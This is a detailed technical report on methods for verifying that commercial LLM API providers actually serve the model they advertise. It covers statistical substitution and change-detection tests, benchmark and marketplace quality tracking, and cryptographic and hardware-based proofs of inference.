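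The auditor combines the five p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest:

T = average of tan[π × (0.5 − p)] over the five questions

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π

If one question has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005. Averaging the five p-values would give 0.4, which would hide the evidence from the one informative question.

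Miao and colleagues tested 16 current models, with each posing as each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and building the reference record cost between 6 and 96 cents per model. In simulations based on the stored records, ten answers per question were enough to identify the substitute correctly 99.9% of the time, provided it was one of the 16.

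The weakness is that the audits often raise false alarms when a service changes a model's settings but not the model. The researchers tried 26 such changes. After slight changes, such as an added neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. After moderate changes, such as a request to answer in a particular data format, DeepSeek's model passed at most 1%. After large changes, such as a new persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit.

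### How many queries a partial substitution takes

Auditors usually choose the number of requests by habit or budget. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that calculates the number before the audit starts. Its prompts ask for random output, such as a string of eight digits. Models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases. The auditor collects such strings from the promised model and from likely substitutes, then trains software to score how much a string differs from the promised model's typical output. A string that scores above a threshold is called a tell, and the tell rate is the share of the substitute's answers that are tells.

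If a single tell is enough to flag the endpoint, the auditor needs

queries = ln(1 ÷ error) ÷ (share substituted × tell rate)

where the error is the accepted probability of missing the substitution. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% error, the provider substitutes 10% of queries and the tell rate is 5%. The formula gives ln(20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05), or about 600 queries. This is easy to check. Each query has a 0.5% chance of producing a tell, and the chance of getting none in 600 queries is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, which is about 5%. With a tell rate of 50%, 60 queries would be enough.

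The formula works only if the promised model almost never produces a tell. To keep false positives at 5% over 600 queries, the model must average no more than one tell in 12,000 answers (0.05 ÷ 600). To be 95% sure of that, an auditor would need to see about 36,000 answers from the trusted endpoint with no tells. The audit therefore needs a reference record about 60 times as large as the audit itself, though the auditor can reuse it.

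If no tell is rare enough, the auditor has to count tells and look for more than the promised model would produce. The number of queries needed then grows with the square of the dilution. If the provider halves the share of queries it sends to the substitute model, the auditor needs about four times as many queries, whereas the formula above would only double the number.

The count can also show how much the provider is substituting:

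share substituted = (observed rate − promised model's rate) ÷ (substitute's rate − promised model's rate)

If 25% of all the answers are tells, and tells make up 5% of the promised model's answers and 85% of the substitute's, the provider is sending about a quarter of the queries to the substitute. An auditor who doesn't know which model the substitute is can calculate only a minimum for that share.

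Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 models by mixing real answers from pairs of them. With 80 queries and 30% of answers substituted, it detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. Its estimates of the substituted share were off by about 4 percentage points. But the 85% average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs because the method couldn't separate their answers well enough. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as different versions of Qwen3. The results may well not apply when a provider replaces a model with a smaller one from the same family.

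IRIS can also detect differences that are not caused by a swapped model. It found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same open-weight model. The researchers attribute these to quantization and to the low-level software that runs the model.

### Reading the token probabilities

Some services can return the probabilities behind an answer, usually as logarithms and for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These probabilities contain far more information than the answer alone. Suppose an update changes the probability of a token from 30% to 31%. An auditor who sees only answers would need about 33,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With access to the probabilities, the auditor could see the change directly after a few requests, give or take small fluctuations caused by rounding.

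*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* turns this into a very cheap test. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the top candidates. After repeating this several times in each of two periods, the auditor averages the values for each token and calculates

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

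If three tokens had averages of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 before, and −0.6, −1.3 and −2.5 after, S would be (0.1 + 0.2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.1. As in the MMD test, shuffling the individual replies between the periods shows whether 0.1 is larger than the usual fluctuation.

One short prompt is enough to test for a change because retraining or quantizing a model normally changes nearly all its weights, which affects its replies to everything. The researchers created 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some changed by as little as one training step on a single conversation. They then measured how often each test scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one, where guessing would give 50%. The token-probability test did so 91.5% of the time, a repeated multiple-choice algebra exam 87.8%, and MMD 67.0%. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, running one round of prompts every hour for a year would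 cost $0.14 for token probabilities, $332 for the algebra exam and $146 for MMD.

Frequent testing needs a strict threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, testing an unchanged endpoint 24 times a day would raise about 1.2 false alarms daily. When the researchers monitored 189 real endpoints for more than four months, they counted a change only if S was over 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

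The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them, and according to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025. A provider can also make the test more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. A test of the first token may also miss a change that only makes answers shorter.

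An auditor with a reference copy can compare the copy's probabilities directly with the endpoint's, without waiting for a change. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software methods they tried, but different chips and serving programs also shifted the values in their tests. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee needed the provider to disclose only one log probability per returned token to tell descendants of a known model from similar models in the same family, with scores of 85% to 100% on the scale above. They couldn't tell which descendant was answering, and hostile hidden instructions defeated the method. They recommend using it to decide which endpoints to investigate, not as proof.

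### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin and colleagues get much of this sensitivity from the answers alone by using border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature zero the software picks the most likely token, so for most prompts the reply is always the same and a small change in the model has no visible effect. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding errors determine which one is picked, so the reply varies. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, and then the same token is picked every time.

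The effect follows from how temperature works. If one token's score is ahead of the other's by a gap g, and no other token is in contention, the software picks the leader at temperature T with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g/T))

For a gap of 0.05, this is 51% at temperature 1, which is nearly impossible to distinguish from a tie, and 99% at temperature 0.01.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one reply. The auditor then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts. To check for a change later, the auditor sends each prompt three more times, or 15 requests in total. If a prompt still has two equally likely replies, there is a 25% chance that all three replies will match. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so if none of the five prompts gets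 more than one distinct reply, that is strong evidence of a change.

On altered open-weight models, this method scored 90% on the same scale as before, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that used only answers, a temperature-zero version of MMD, cost $67 a year to reach 88%. The researchers found at least one border input for about three-quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. The method fails where a service hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token the model produced.

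In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They could confirm one of these changes from a public record. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

### Which tests work for which sellers

The choice of test depends mainly on what the auditor has to compare the endpoint with.

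| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests to the endpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based test | A reference copy of the weights | 100 | Misses most 8-bit versions |
| MMD | Answers from a reference copy or trusted endpoint | 250 | Misses partial substitution |
| LLMmap | Recorded answers from many known models | 8 | Ignores small changes by design |
| Miao and colleagues' choice questions | Recorded answers from a trusted endpoint | 250 | Often fails the right model with altered settings |
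| IRIS | Recorded answers from a trusted endpoint and, to name a substitute, from likely substitutes | 80 in the main experiment | Poor at separating close relatives |
| Token-probability tracking | Token probabilities, now and earlier | About 10 | Few endpoints return them |
| Border inputs | Earlier answers from the same endpoint | 15 | Needs to see the first token |

An auditor checking a host of an open-weight model can use any of these. If the service is a reseller of a private model, the auditor can get reference answers from the developer's own service. Outsiders checking the developer itself can compare its current answers only with its earlier ones, including token probabilities if it provides them.

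MMD and the choice questions can also compare an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones, if someone saved them. The date of the saved answers affects which changes a test can detect. Log probability tracking compared each day's replies with the previous day's, so a change that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks might never have crossed the threshold. Answers saved on launch day would reveal such a change, but not a cut the provider had already made by then.

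Comparing a private model's answers with its earlier ones can show that the service changed, but not that it got worse. An improved model, a new hidden instruction and a cut in precision can all change which of two equally likely tokens the model picks. The customers Together redirected got a newer model with twice as many weights. At a host called Chutes, the token-probability researchers detected a change that left the probabilities the same and altered only the text attached to them. They think this was a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. To find out whether a change did harm, the auditor has to give the model tasks with known answers and compare its scores.

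## Benchmark services and quality tracking

Several organisations test commercial endpoints on tasks with known answers and publish the scores. These scores can show whether a service got worse, not only whether it changed. The smallest drop they can reveal depends mainly on the number of questions.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a cut lowers this to 79%. A tester wants a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop:

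questions per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ drop²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The variance measures how much chance affects the result on one question. If each version answers its own random set of questions, the two variances add up to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The formula then gives 7.84 × 0.32 ÷ 0.01², or about 25,000 questions for each version.

Much of that variance comes from one version getting easier questions by chance. Giving both versions the same questions removes this source, and the variance is then roughly the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If that share is 4%, about 3,100 questions are enough.

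Kübler and colleagues built a test on this idea, which goes back to the statistician McNemar in 1947. The test ignores questions that both versions got right or both got wrong, and counts how many answers flipped from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If a change is harmless, a flip is equally likely to go either way. Suppose that 124 of 3,100 questions flip, 78 from right to wrong and 46 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by about 1 point. A fair coin would come up heads at least 78 times in 124 tosses only about 0.3% of the time, so the drop is probably real.

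The number of flipped answers alone doesn't show whether a model got worse. Even reruns of an unchanged model flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of answers. One 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7% of answers without losing accuracy, while storing the same model's working data at 8 bits flipped 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. Over 25,282 questions, the paired test detected that loss with a p-value below 0.002%. Treating the two scores as independent would have more than doubled the standard error and made the result borderline.

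The test also flagged a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 questions. This is close to the limit of what the test can detect, because by the researchers' power formula it would catch a real drop of that size only about two-thirds of the time.

These comparisons used temperature zero, but customers usually get randomly sampled answers. On one benchmark, raising the temperature to just 0.3 flipped about 20% of answers, which makes pairing much less helpful.

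| Comparison | Questions per version to detect a 1-point drop | A 3-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 25,000 | 2,800 |
| Same questions, 20% flip | 15,700 | 1,700 |
| Same questions, 4% flip | 3,100 | 350 |

A tester can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. If a change affects all the questions similarly, ten answers to each of 1,570 questions are about as informative as one answer to each of 15,700. A tester with few good questions can therefore compensate by paying for more answers to each one.

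Leaving out questions whose answers never flip between right and wrong also saves money. Kübler and colleagues had a model answer 12,032 questions ten times each, and it got 5,604 of them right every time or wrong every time. Removing those questions shortened the test by almost half, and it still caught 86% to 89% of the flips in two cheaper setups.

Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of ±1 point should be between ±1.7 and ±2.5 points.

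### Comparing hosts with a reference copy

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026 to compare hosts of the same open-weight model. It runs its own copy of the published weights and counts that copy's score as 100%. According to the firm's *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, each endpoint gets 500 tool-calling tasks three times, 250 very hard academic questions ten times, and 25 questions about long documents 25 times, for a total of 4,625 answers. The firm flags an endpoint if the 95% confidence interval for its score doesn't include 100%. It also publishes the settings of its own copy, so a host that disagrees with a score can repeat the test.

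In the first results, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 limited answer length so strictly that the model was cut off while still reasoning, and the worst scored half the reference's score or less on the academic questions. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints got 22% of the tool-calling tasks right, compared with 37% for the reference. The lowest-scoring endpoints produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference, and buyers can look for low token counts on their bills.

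The index gives equal weight to the three kinds of task, so an endpoint that gets half the reference score on one and matches it on the others scores 83%. The confidence intervals reflect only how much scores vary when the firm repeats the same questions. They can show that an endpoint does worse on those 25 long-document questions, but not how it would do on a buyer's own documents. With 95% intervals, about one in 20 endpoints that match the reference will get a flag by chance.

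Artificial Analysis adds a note about an endpoint's shortcomings to the endpoint's result but imposes no other penalty. Publicity can be enough to get providers to improve their service. Azure and Groq raised their scores to the top level within days of Artificial Analysis's 2025 test of gpt-oss-120b.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a one-off test of several open-weight models at different hosts. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and averaged four runs. Epoch AI concluded that the choice of host affected scores more than anything else, and that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. It counted a request as wrong if it still failed after up to three retries, so some low scores came from failed requests rather than wrong answers. gpt-oss-120b on Amazon did equally well at all three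 reasoning levels because the marketplace between Epoch AI and Amazon hadn't passed on the setting correctly.

### Verifiers run by the model's developer

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. After complaints that Kimi K2 handled tools badly at some hosts, it began sending each host the same 4,000 requests and comparing the responses with those of its own service. The main score in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures whether the two services decide to call a tool on the same requests:

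score = 2 × requests where both call a tool ÷ (host's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls)

Moonshot's own service doesn't score 100% when it repeats the test, because the model samples its answers randomly. It averaged 84% for the September version of K2 and 76% for K2 Thinking. Moonshot set the pass marks slightly below its own lowest scores, at 80% and 73%. Four endpoints failed the test on 15 November 2025.

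| Host and model | Host's tool calls | Moonshot's tool calls | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, K2 September version | 644 | 1,274 | 50.6% | 80% |
| Groq, K2 September version | 1,042 | 1,274 | 69.5% | 80% |
| Chutes, K2 Thinking | 3,657 | 1,958 | 68.1% | 73% |
| Novita, K2 Thinking | 1,778 | 1,958 | 72.2% | 73% |

Nebius's score implies that it called a tool on only about 485 of the 1,274 requests where Moonshot did. Chutes called a tool on nearly every request, but its score is still close to the pass mark because a service that called a tool on all 4,000 requests would get 66%. The score is therefore much more useful for detecting a model that uses tools too rarely than one that uses them too often.

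Moonshot also checks whether each tool call has the right format. Several hosts of the September version got only about 72% right, but vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that many hosts use to serve models, got 76% and 73% in Moonshot's own tests. The hosts were therefore probably running ordinary software without a feature that enforces the format, and their low scores aren't evidence that they had cut precision.

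Moonshot named the low scorers and told hosts which software versions and settings to use. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer also used the verifier to debug vLLM's handling of K2's tool calls, which led to corrected chat templates.

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader verifier that also tests images, competition mathematics and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot traced many of the earlier complaints to wrong sampling settings, so the new verifier checks these first. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and has promised a public leaderboard.

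### Marketplace controls

Since August 2025, the marketplace OpenRouter has checked whether each tool call made in response to its customers' requests has valid syntax, names a tool that the customer supplied and fits the required format. Clark (2025) reported in *Provider Variance* that OpenRouter had checked billions of calls. Some hosts receive harder requests than others because their customers differ, so OpenRouter also runs benchmarks.

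OpenRouter introduced automatic quality controls in March 2026. They compared each host with others serving the same model and moved outliers to the back of the queue (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). This kind of relative rating can't show a general decline. If three hosts score 80, 79 and 78 and all fall by 10 points, the gaps between them stay the same and OpenRouter flags none of them. Leaderboards based on votes between two models' answers have the same limitation, because if all the models get equally worse, people will vote much as before.

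OpenRouter evaluates hosts using GPQA Diamond, with ten passes through the questions by default, and a simulated airline customer service test. It publishes each host's scores. It now compares them with a fixed baseline, which according to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* is the median score of a model's hosts during roughly the first 21 days of testing. OpenRouter moves a host down the queue if its average over the past 32 days is more than two standard deviations below that baseline.

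A fixed baseline can reveal a decline that all the hosts share. But Oliva also wrote that hosts differ most just after a model's launch, while they are still fixing bugs, so a baseline set then may be too low. Suppose the median is 70 in the first three weeks and rises to 80 after repairs. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the threshold stays at 64, and a typical host can then lose 16 points before moving down. The 32-day average also delays detection. Eight days after a sudden 10-point drop, a host's average will have fallen only about 2.5 points if the tests are evenly spaced.

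Hosts that move down the queue can still get business from customers who choose by price. In 2025, Clark had announced a tougher plan to show low scorers their results privately, then remove them until they fixed their problems. The milder system seems to have helped. Within days of its launch, Oliva reported that the share of requests with a faulty tool call had fallen by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, from about 8% to about 1%.

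Oliva blamed most of the differences between hosts on the software that reads tool calls, and found that quantization alone had no measurable effect on those calls. This doesn't rule out losses on other work, such as very long documents. The operator of another marketplace, Glama, wrote in a comment on Hacker News' *Kimi vendor verifier* that it had delisted all its outside hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization", but gave no evidence.

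### Daily trackers

Independent programmers run public trackers to check whether an AI developer's own service is getting worse. The company MarginLab gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. *Did They Nerf Claude?* tests Claude models on 50 GPQA Diamond questions twice a day. Both use ordinary subscriptions, so they test a product that customers use.

Fifty questions are too few to judge a model's quality each day. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or nearly 6 points, so an unchanged model could easily score anywhere from 70% to 90%. A tracker that runs two tests a day at a 5% false-positive rate would also report about 18 false drops a year for a model that never changed.

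In early 2026, a Hacker News user noted that MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. Another complained that a daily score had to move by 14 points to count as significant. MarginLab's developer agreed that daily results weren't very useful and recommended the weekly ones. The monthly drop is better evidence than a daily change because, if the model solves about half the tasks, the standard error of a comparison between two months is just under 2 points, so chance would seldom produce a 4-point drop. But an update to Claude Code's instructions or tools could have caused the drop as easily as a change to the model.

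A co-author of SWE-bench, a related programming test, advised MarginLab to use 300 tasks and run them five to ten times a day. MarginLab's developer said 50 tasks cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so following this advice would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab instead uses a $200-a-month subscription, and its usage caps limit how much MarginLab can test.

*Did They Nerf Claude?* deleted 27 runs from its record, 21 of them because the account had reached its usage limit or the service had partly failed. The deletions make the remaining scores easier to compare, but they may remove the times when the service performed worst.

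Benenson (2026), in *Introducing: Code Canary*, instead asked programmers to rate their own coding sessions. Anthropic asks for similar ratings in Claude Code but does not publish the results. Ratings cover real work rather than a fixed set of questions, but they reflect the difficulty of the work and the user's expectations as well as the model's quality. On Hacker News, the developer of another AI product described announcing improvements that had not gone live, after which users wrote in to say that the old quality was back.

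### What published scores miss

Benchmark scores can go out of date without anyone noticing. Artificial Analysis dates its results and describes them as snapshots rather than live monitoring, so a host that cuts precision a week after a test keeps its old score until the next one. Launch-week scores can also be unfairly low, because hosts often have bugs that they soon fix.

A test can also use different settings from the customer's. Artificial Analysis selects the highest reasoning level each endpoint offers, so its index wouldn't reveal a cut in the default level. API tests would have missed all three changes behind the Claude Code complaints in spring 2026, because none of them affected the API. The software that operates a model also affects its coding performance. Epoch AI found that changing only that software could shift scores on a coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for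 Kimi K2 Thinking.

Most of the questions in these tests are public, including half of Moonshot's. A provider could recognise them and send them to a better model, although none of these testers has reported catching a provider doing so. A more ordinary risk is that hosts test their cost-saving changes on the same benchmarks and keep any that don't lower the scores. Quality could then fall for buyers with other kinds of work without lowering any published score.

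### Who pays the testers

Most testers have business ties to the companies they test. Artificial Analysis earns money from corporate subscriptions and private benchmarking, some of it for AI companies. Its founders said in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that nobody pays to appear on the public site. Moonshot AI pays for a test that ranks its competitors, and its announcement of new results, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), also promoted Moonshot's own service. OpenRouter depends on the hosts it rates and calls them partners. It also paid for Epoch AI's requests on its platform. Epoch AI disclosed the payment and kept control of what it published.

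None of these ties proves bias, and the testers have reasons to be accurate. Artificial Analysis would have little to sell if buyers stopped trusting its scores, and Moonshot's hosts can rerun much of its test. But a tester with business ties may be slower to publish poor results, as OpenRouter was when it withheld its full data in 2025 to give hosts time to improve.

Developers sometimes give free credits to popular benchmarks, according to a SWE-bench co-author. This can let a developer identify the tester's account and give it better service, so Artificial Analysis also tests developers through accounts that don't carry its name.

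### A better test

A more reliable tester would ask a model a set of questions at launch, save the answers, then ask the same questions every month through ordinary paid accounts. The questions should be unpublished, but the provider still sees every question its model answers and could learn to recognise repeats. The tester should therefore spread the questions over several accounts and replace some questions each month. When comparing two rounds, it should score only the questions that appear in both.

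A tester who collects ten answers to each of 500 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 1.8 points, if single answers flip 20% of the time. Each round would cost $550 at 11 cents per answer, the price of the lawyer's contract review on GPT-6 Astra. Testing through a subscription would take longer. One Plus account would need at least 23 days to collect 5,000 answers at OpenAI's upper estimate of 45 Astra messages every five hours. Collecting 1,000 answers would take under five days, but the tester would reliably detect only drops of about 4 points or more.

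The tester also needs to check the test itself. It should usually show no drop between two sets of answers from an unchanged model, and it should show a drop when reasoning effort is deliberately set low instead of left at the normal service level. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an earlier method with similar checks.

Between rounds, the tester could cheaply test for changes in the output distribution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that older audit methods cost too much for regular use across many services, so most model updates go unmonitored. Hourly checks for border inputs cost a few dollars a year, and the tester could run the full benchmark early if a check detected a change.

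Benchmark services should publish each score with its date, margin of error and number of failed requests. They should also report results separately for each kind of task, because an average can hide a large loss on one kind.

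## Proof that the promised model was run

Benchmarks and statistical tests can't show which model wrote the answer a lawyer received last Tuesday, and a provider that recognises a tester can give it better service. The alternative is for the provider to supply evidence that buyers can check against their own answers. This evidence has to support the claim

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, x the prompt, W the model's weights, r the random numbers that helped pick the tokens, and F the whole calculation. To prevent later changes to W, the provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. The simplest commitment is a hash, a short string that software computes from the weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that produce the same one. A checker can then repeat the calculation, rely on a chip that vouches for it, or verify a mathematical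 proof.

### Repeating the calculation with the same random numbers

A checker who has the weights can't just rerun the prompt and compare the texts, because they differ even when the model is the same. This is mainly because tokens are chosen at random and, to a much smaller extent, because of rounding errors.

Token-DiFR, a method that *DiFR* introduced in November 2025, removes the variation that comes from the random choice. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a number that determines every "random" number the software will draw. For each possible next token, the software calculates

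total = model's score + temperature × random number

and picks the token with the highest total. The provider sends only its normal answer. The checker runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model, draws the same random numbers, and calculates for each token

gap = highest total − total of the token the provider returned

Suppose the temperature is 1. The word "shall" has a score of 2.0 and a random number of 0.3, while "may" has 1.9 and 0.9. Adding each pair gives 2.3 for "shall" and 2.8 for "may", so an honest provider returns "may" and the gap is zero. If the provider returns "shall", the gap is 0.5. In the researchers' tests, rounding rarely changed the choice, and over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

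The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that an altered model gets a higher average than an honest one (guessing gives 0.5). For a 4-bit version of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens. When they considered only thresholds that would flag at most 1% of honest runs, it was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000. The checker needed about 10,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the conversation's working data as reliably.

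The method costs the provider nothing extra. The checker needs the model's weights and suitable chips. But a model can process existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text, and a few spot checks are enough to find a systematic change.

The checker also has to decide which differences are acceptable. One common software package ran the right Qwen model but diverged from the reference about as much as 8-bit working data did, so the researchers left it out of their main honest baseline. They didn't test speculative decoding.

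At temperature zero, the choice of tokens doesn't depend on random numbers, so anyone with the weights can run the check without the host's help. In a 2025 trial of five hosts, Groq and Silicon Flow came close to the precision they advertised. But a dishonest host could serve the full model at temperature zero and a degraded one at other temperatures. To check ordinary requests, buyers need hosts to let them set the seed and to publish how their software picks tokens.

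### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

An altered model often picks the same tokens as the original, so tokens carry little information about the calculation behind them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead has the provider record some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to produce each token.

Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token in its last layer. TOPLOC takes the 128 largest from every 32nd token, because rounding disturbs large values least, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker runs the same text through a trusted copy and counts how many of the 128 differ in their binary exponent, a rough measure of size. The check fails if more than 38 differ. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches, while hidden changes to the prompt caused at least 67 and different models at least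 125. For a 13-billion-weight Llama, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token.

Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models. Activation-DiFR, also from *DiFR*, is more sensitive. Both sides multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which condenses them to a few numbers, and the method measures how far apart the two results are. It detected the 4-bit Qwen model with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

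These fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run it through the large model to get valid fingerprints. *DiFR* argues that this removes the saving, since the provider still has to run the large model. But if processing finished text is three to five times as fast as writing it, the provider could still save 67% to 80% of the large model's writing cost, before subtracting the cost of the small model. Token-DiFR can catch this because the small model will often pick tokens that the large one would not have picked with the same seed.

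### Attestation by trusted hardware

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can run a model in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the software and weights in that area and signs the hashes with a key that the chip maker has certified, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones, without running any part of the model. The buyer's encrypted connection must end inside the protected area, or a provider could show an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

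Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on a single H100 chip.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% |
| Delay before first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% |

For a provider with a busy server, the most important figure is in the last row, an increase of about 3% in the cost of each token. Most users won't notice an extra 11 milliseconds before the first token. But large models run on many chips at once, and protecting the traffic between those chips may cost more.

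With attestation, the buyer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that this includes trusting the maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from its physical behaviour. Attestation also excludes services that run on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. If the software is secret, a buyer can't learn what it does from its hash. It could include a router that sends hard questions elsewhere, so Cai and colleagues want the serving software to be open source.

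### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets anyone who has the commitment check that the committed weights produced the answer. It is a zero-knowledge proof if it reveals nothing else about the weights. The buyer doesn't need the weights or a special chip, and doesn't have to trust the provider.

The check can be much cheaper than the calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers. The checker can instead pick a list r of 4,096 random numbers and test whether

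A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes about 50 million operations, and a wrong C is extremely unlikely to pass. Proof systems apply similar random checks to the whole model, using commitments in place of the matrices.

Producing the proof still takes much longer than running the model. The system in *Sable* (November 2026) took 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which is 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. The proof cost 6.4 cents at public chip prices. The lawyer's contract review, at about 3,000 tokens, would fit within that length. The proof is about 140 MB, and one ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token, and Sable is at the fast end of that range.

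Sable's proofs require exact arithmetic, so the host must serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a sample of text, this version's most likely next token matched the 16-bit model's only 86.3% of the time. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on general knowledge and within 1.7 on school mathematics. These losses may be larger than those from ordinary 8-bit quantization, so a buyer could give up some quality to get the proof. Sable also isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it can't be used for models whose weights must stay private.

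Anthropic's FlashProve, also from November 2026, hides the weights. According to *Sable*, it has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. One H100 chip handled about 111 tokens per second, and each proof was about 18.8 MB. Song puts the cost at 71 to 93 times that of processing the same text normally. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks only one token. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a complete short reply.

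### Proving only a sample

Buyers can detect substitution without a proof for every answer. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, and a buyer later demands proofs for 29 randomly chosen answers. The chance that at least one came from the cheaper model is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%, and the provider can't produce a valid proof for that answer. At Sable's cost, the 29 proofs would come to $1.86. Because buyers choose from their own past answers, the provider can't avoid detection by treating known testers better.

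Another way to reduce the provider's work is to prove only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the provider commit to all the intermediate values before it knows which ones the checker will examine. The checker then follows a random path from the output back to the input and recalculates each value on it. This cuts the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds, but the method is designed to detect models that behave very differently from the promised one, and it reveals parts of the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested proofs of randomly chosen layers on models as large as Llama 2 70B, though it ran the largest model only once.

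Song's system also checks samples, but it works with the ordinary arithmetic that providers already use and is designed to hide private weights. But by default, a provider could skip almost half the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. Even one of the lighter settings took 450 seconds of chip time for a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion weights.

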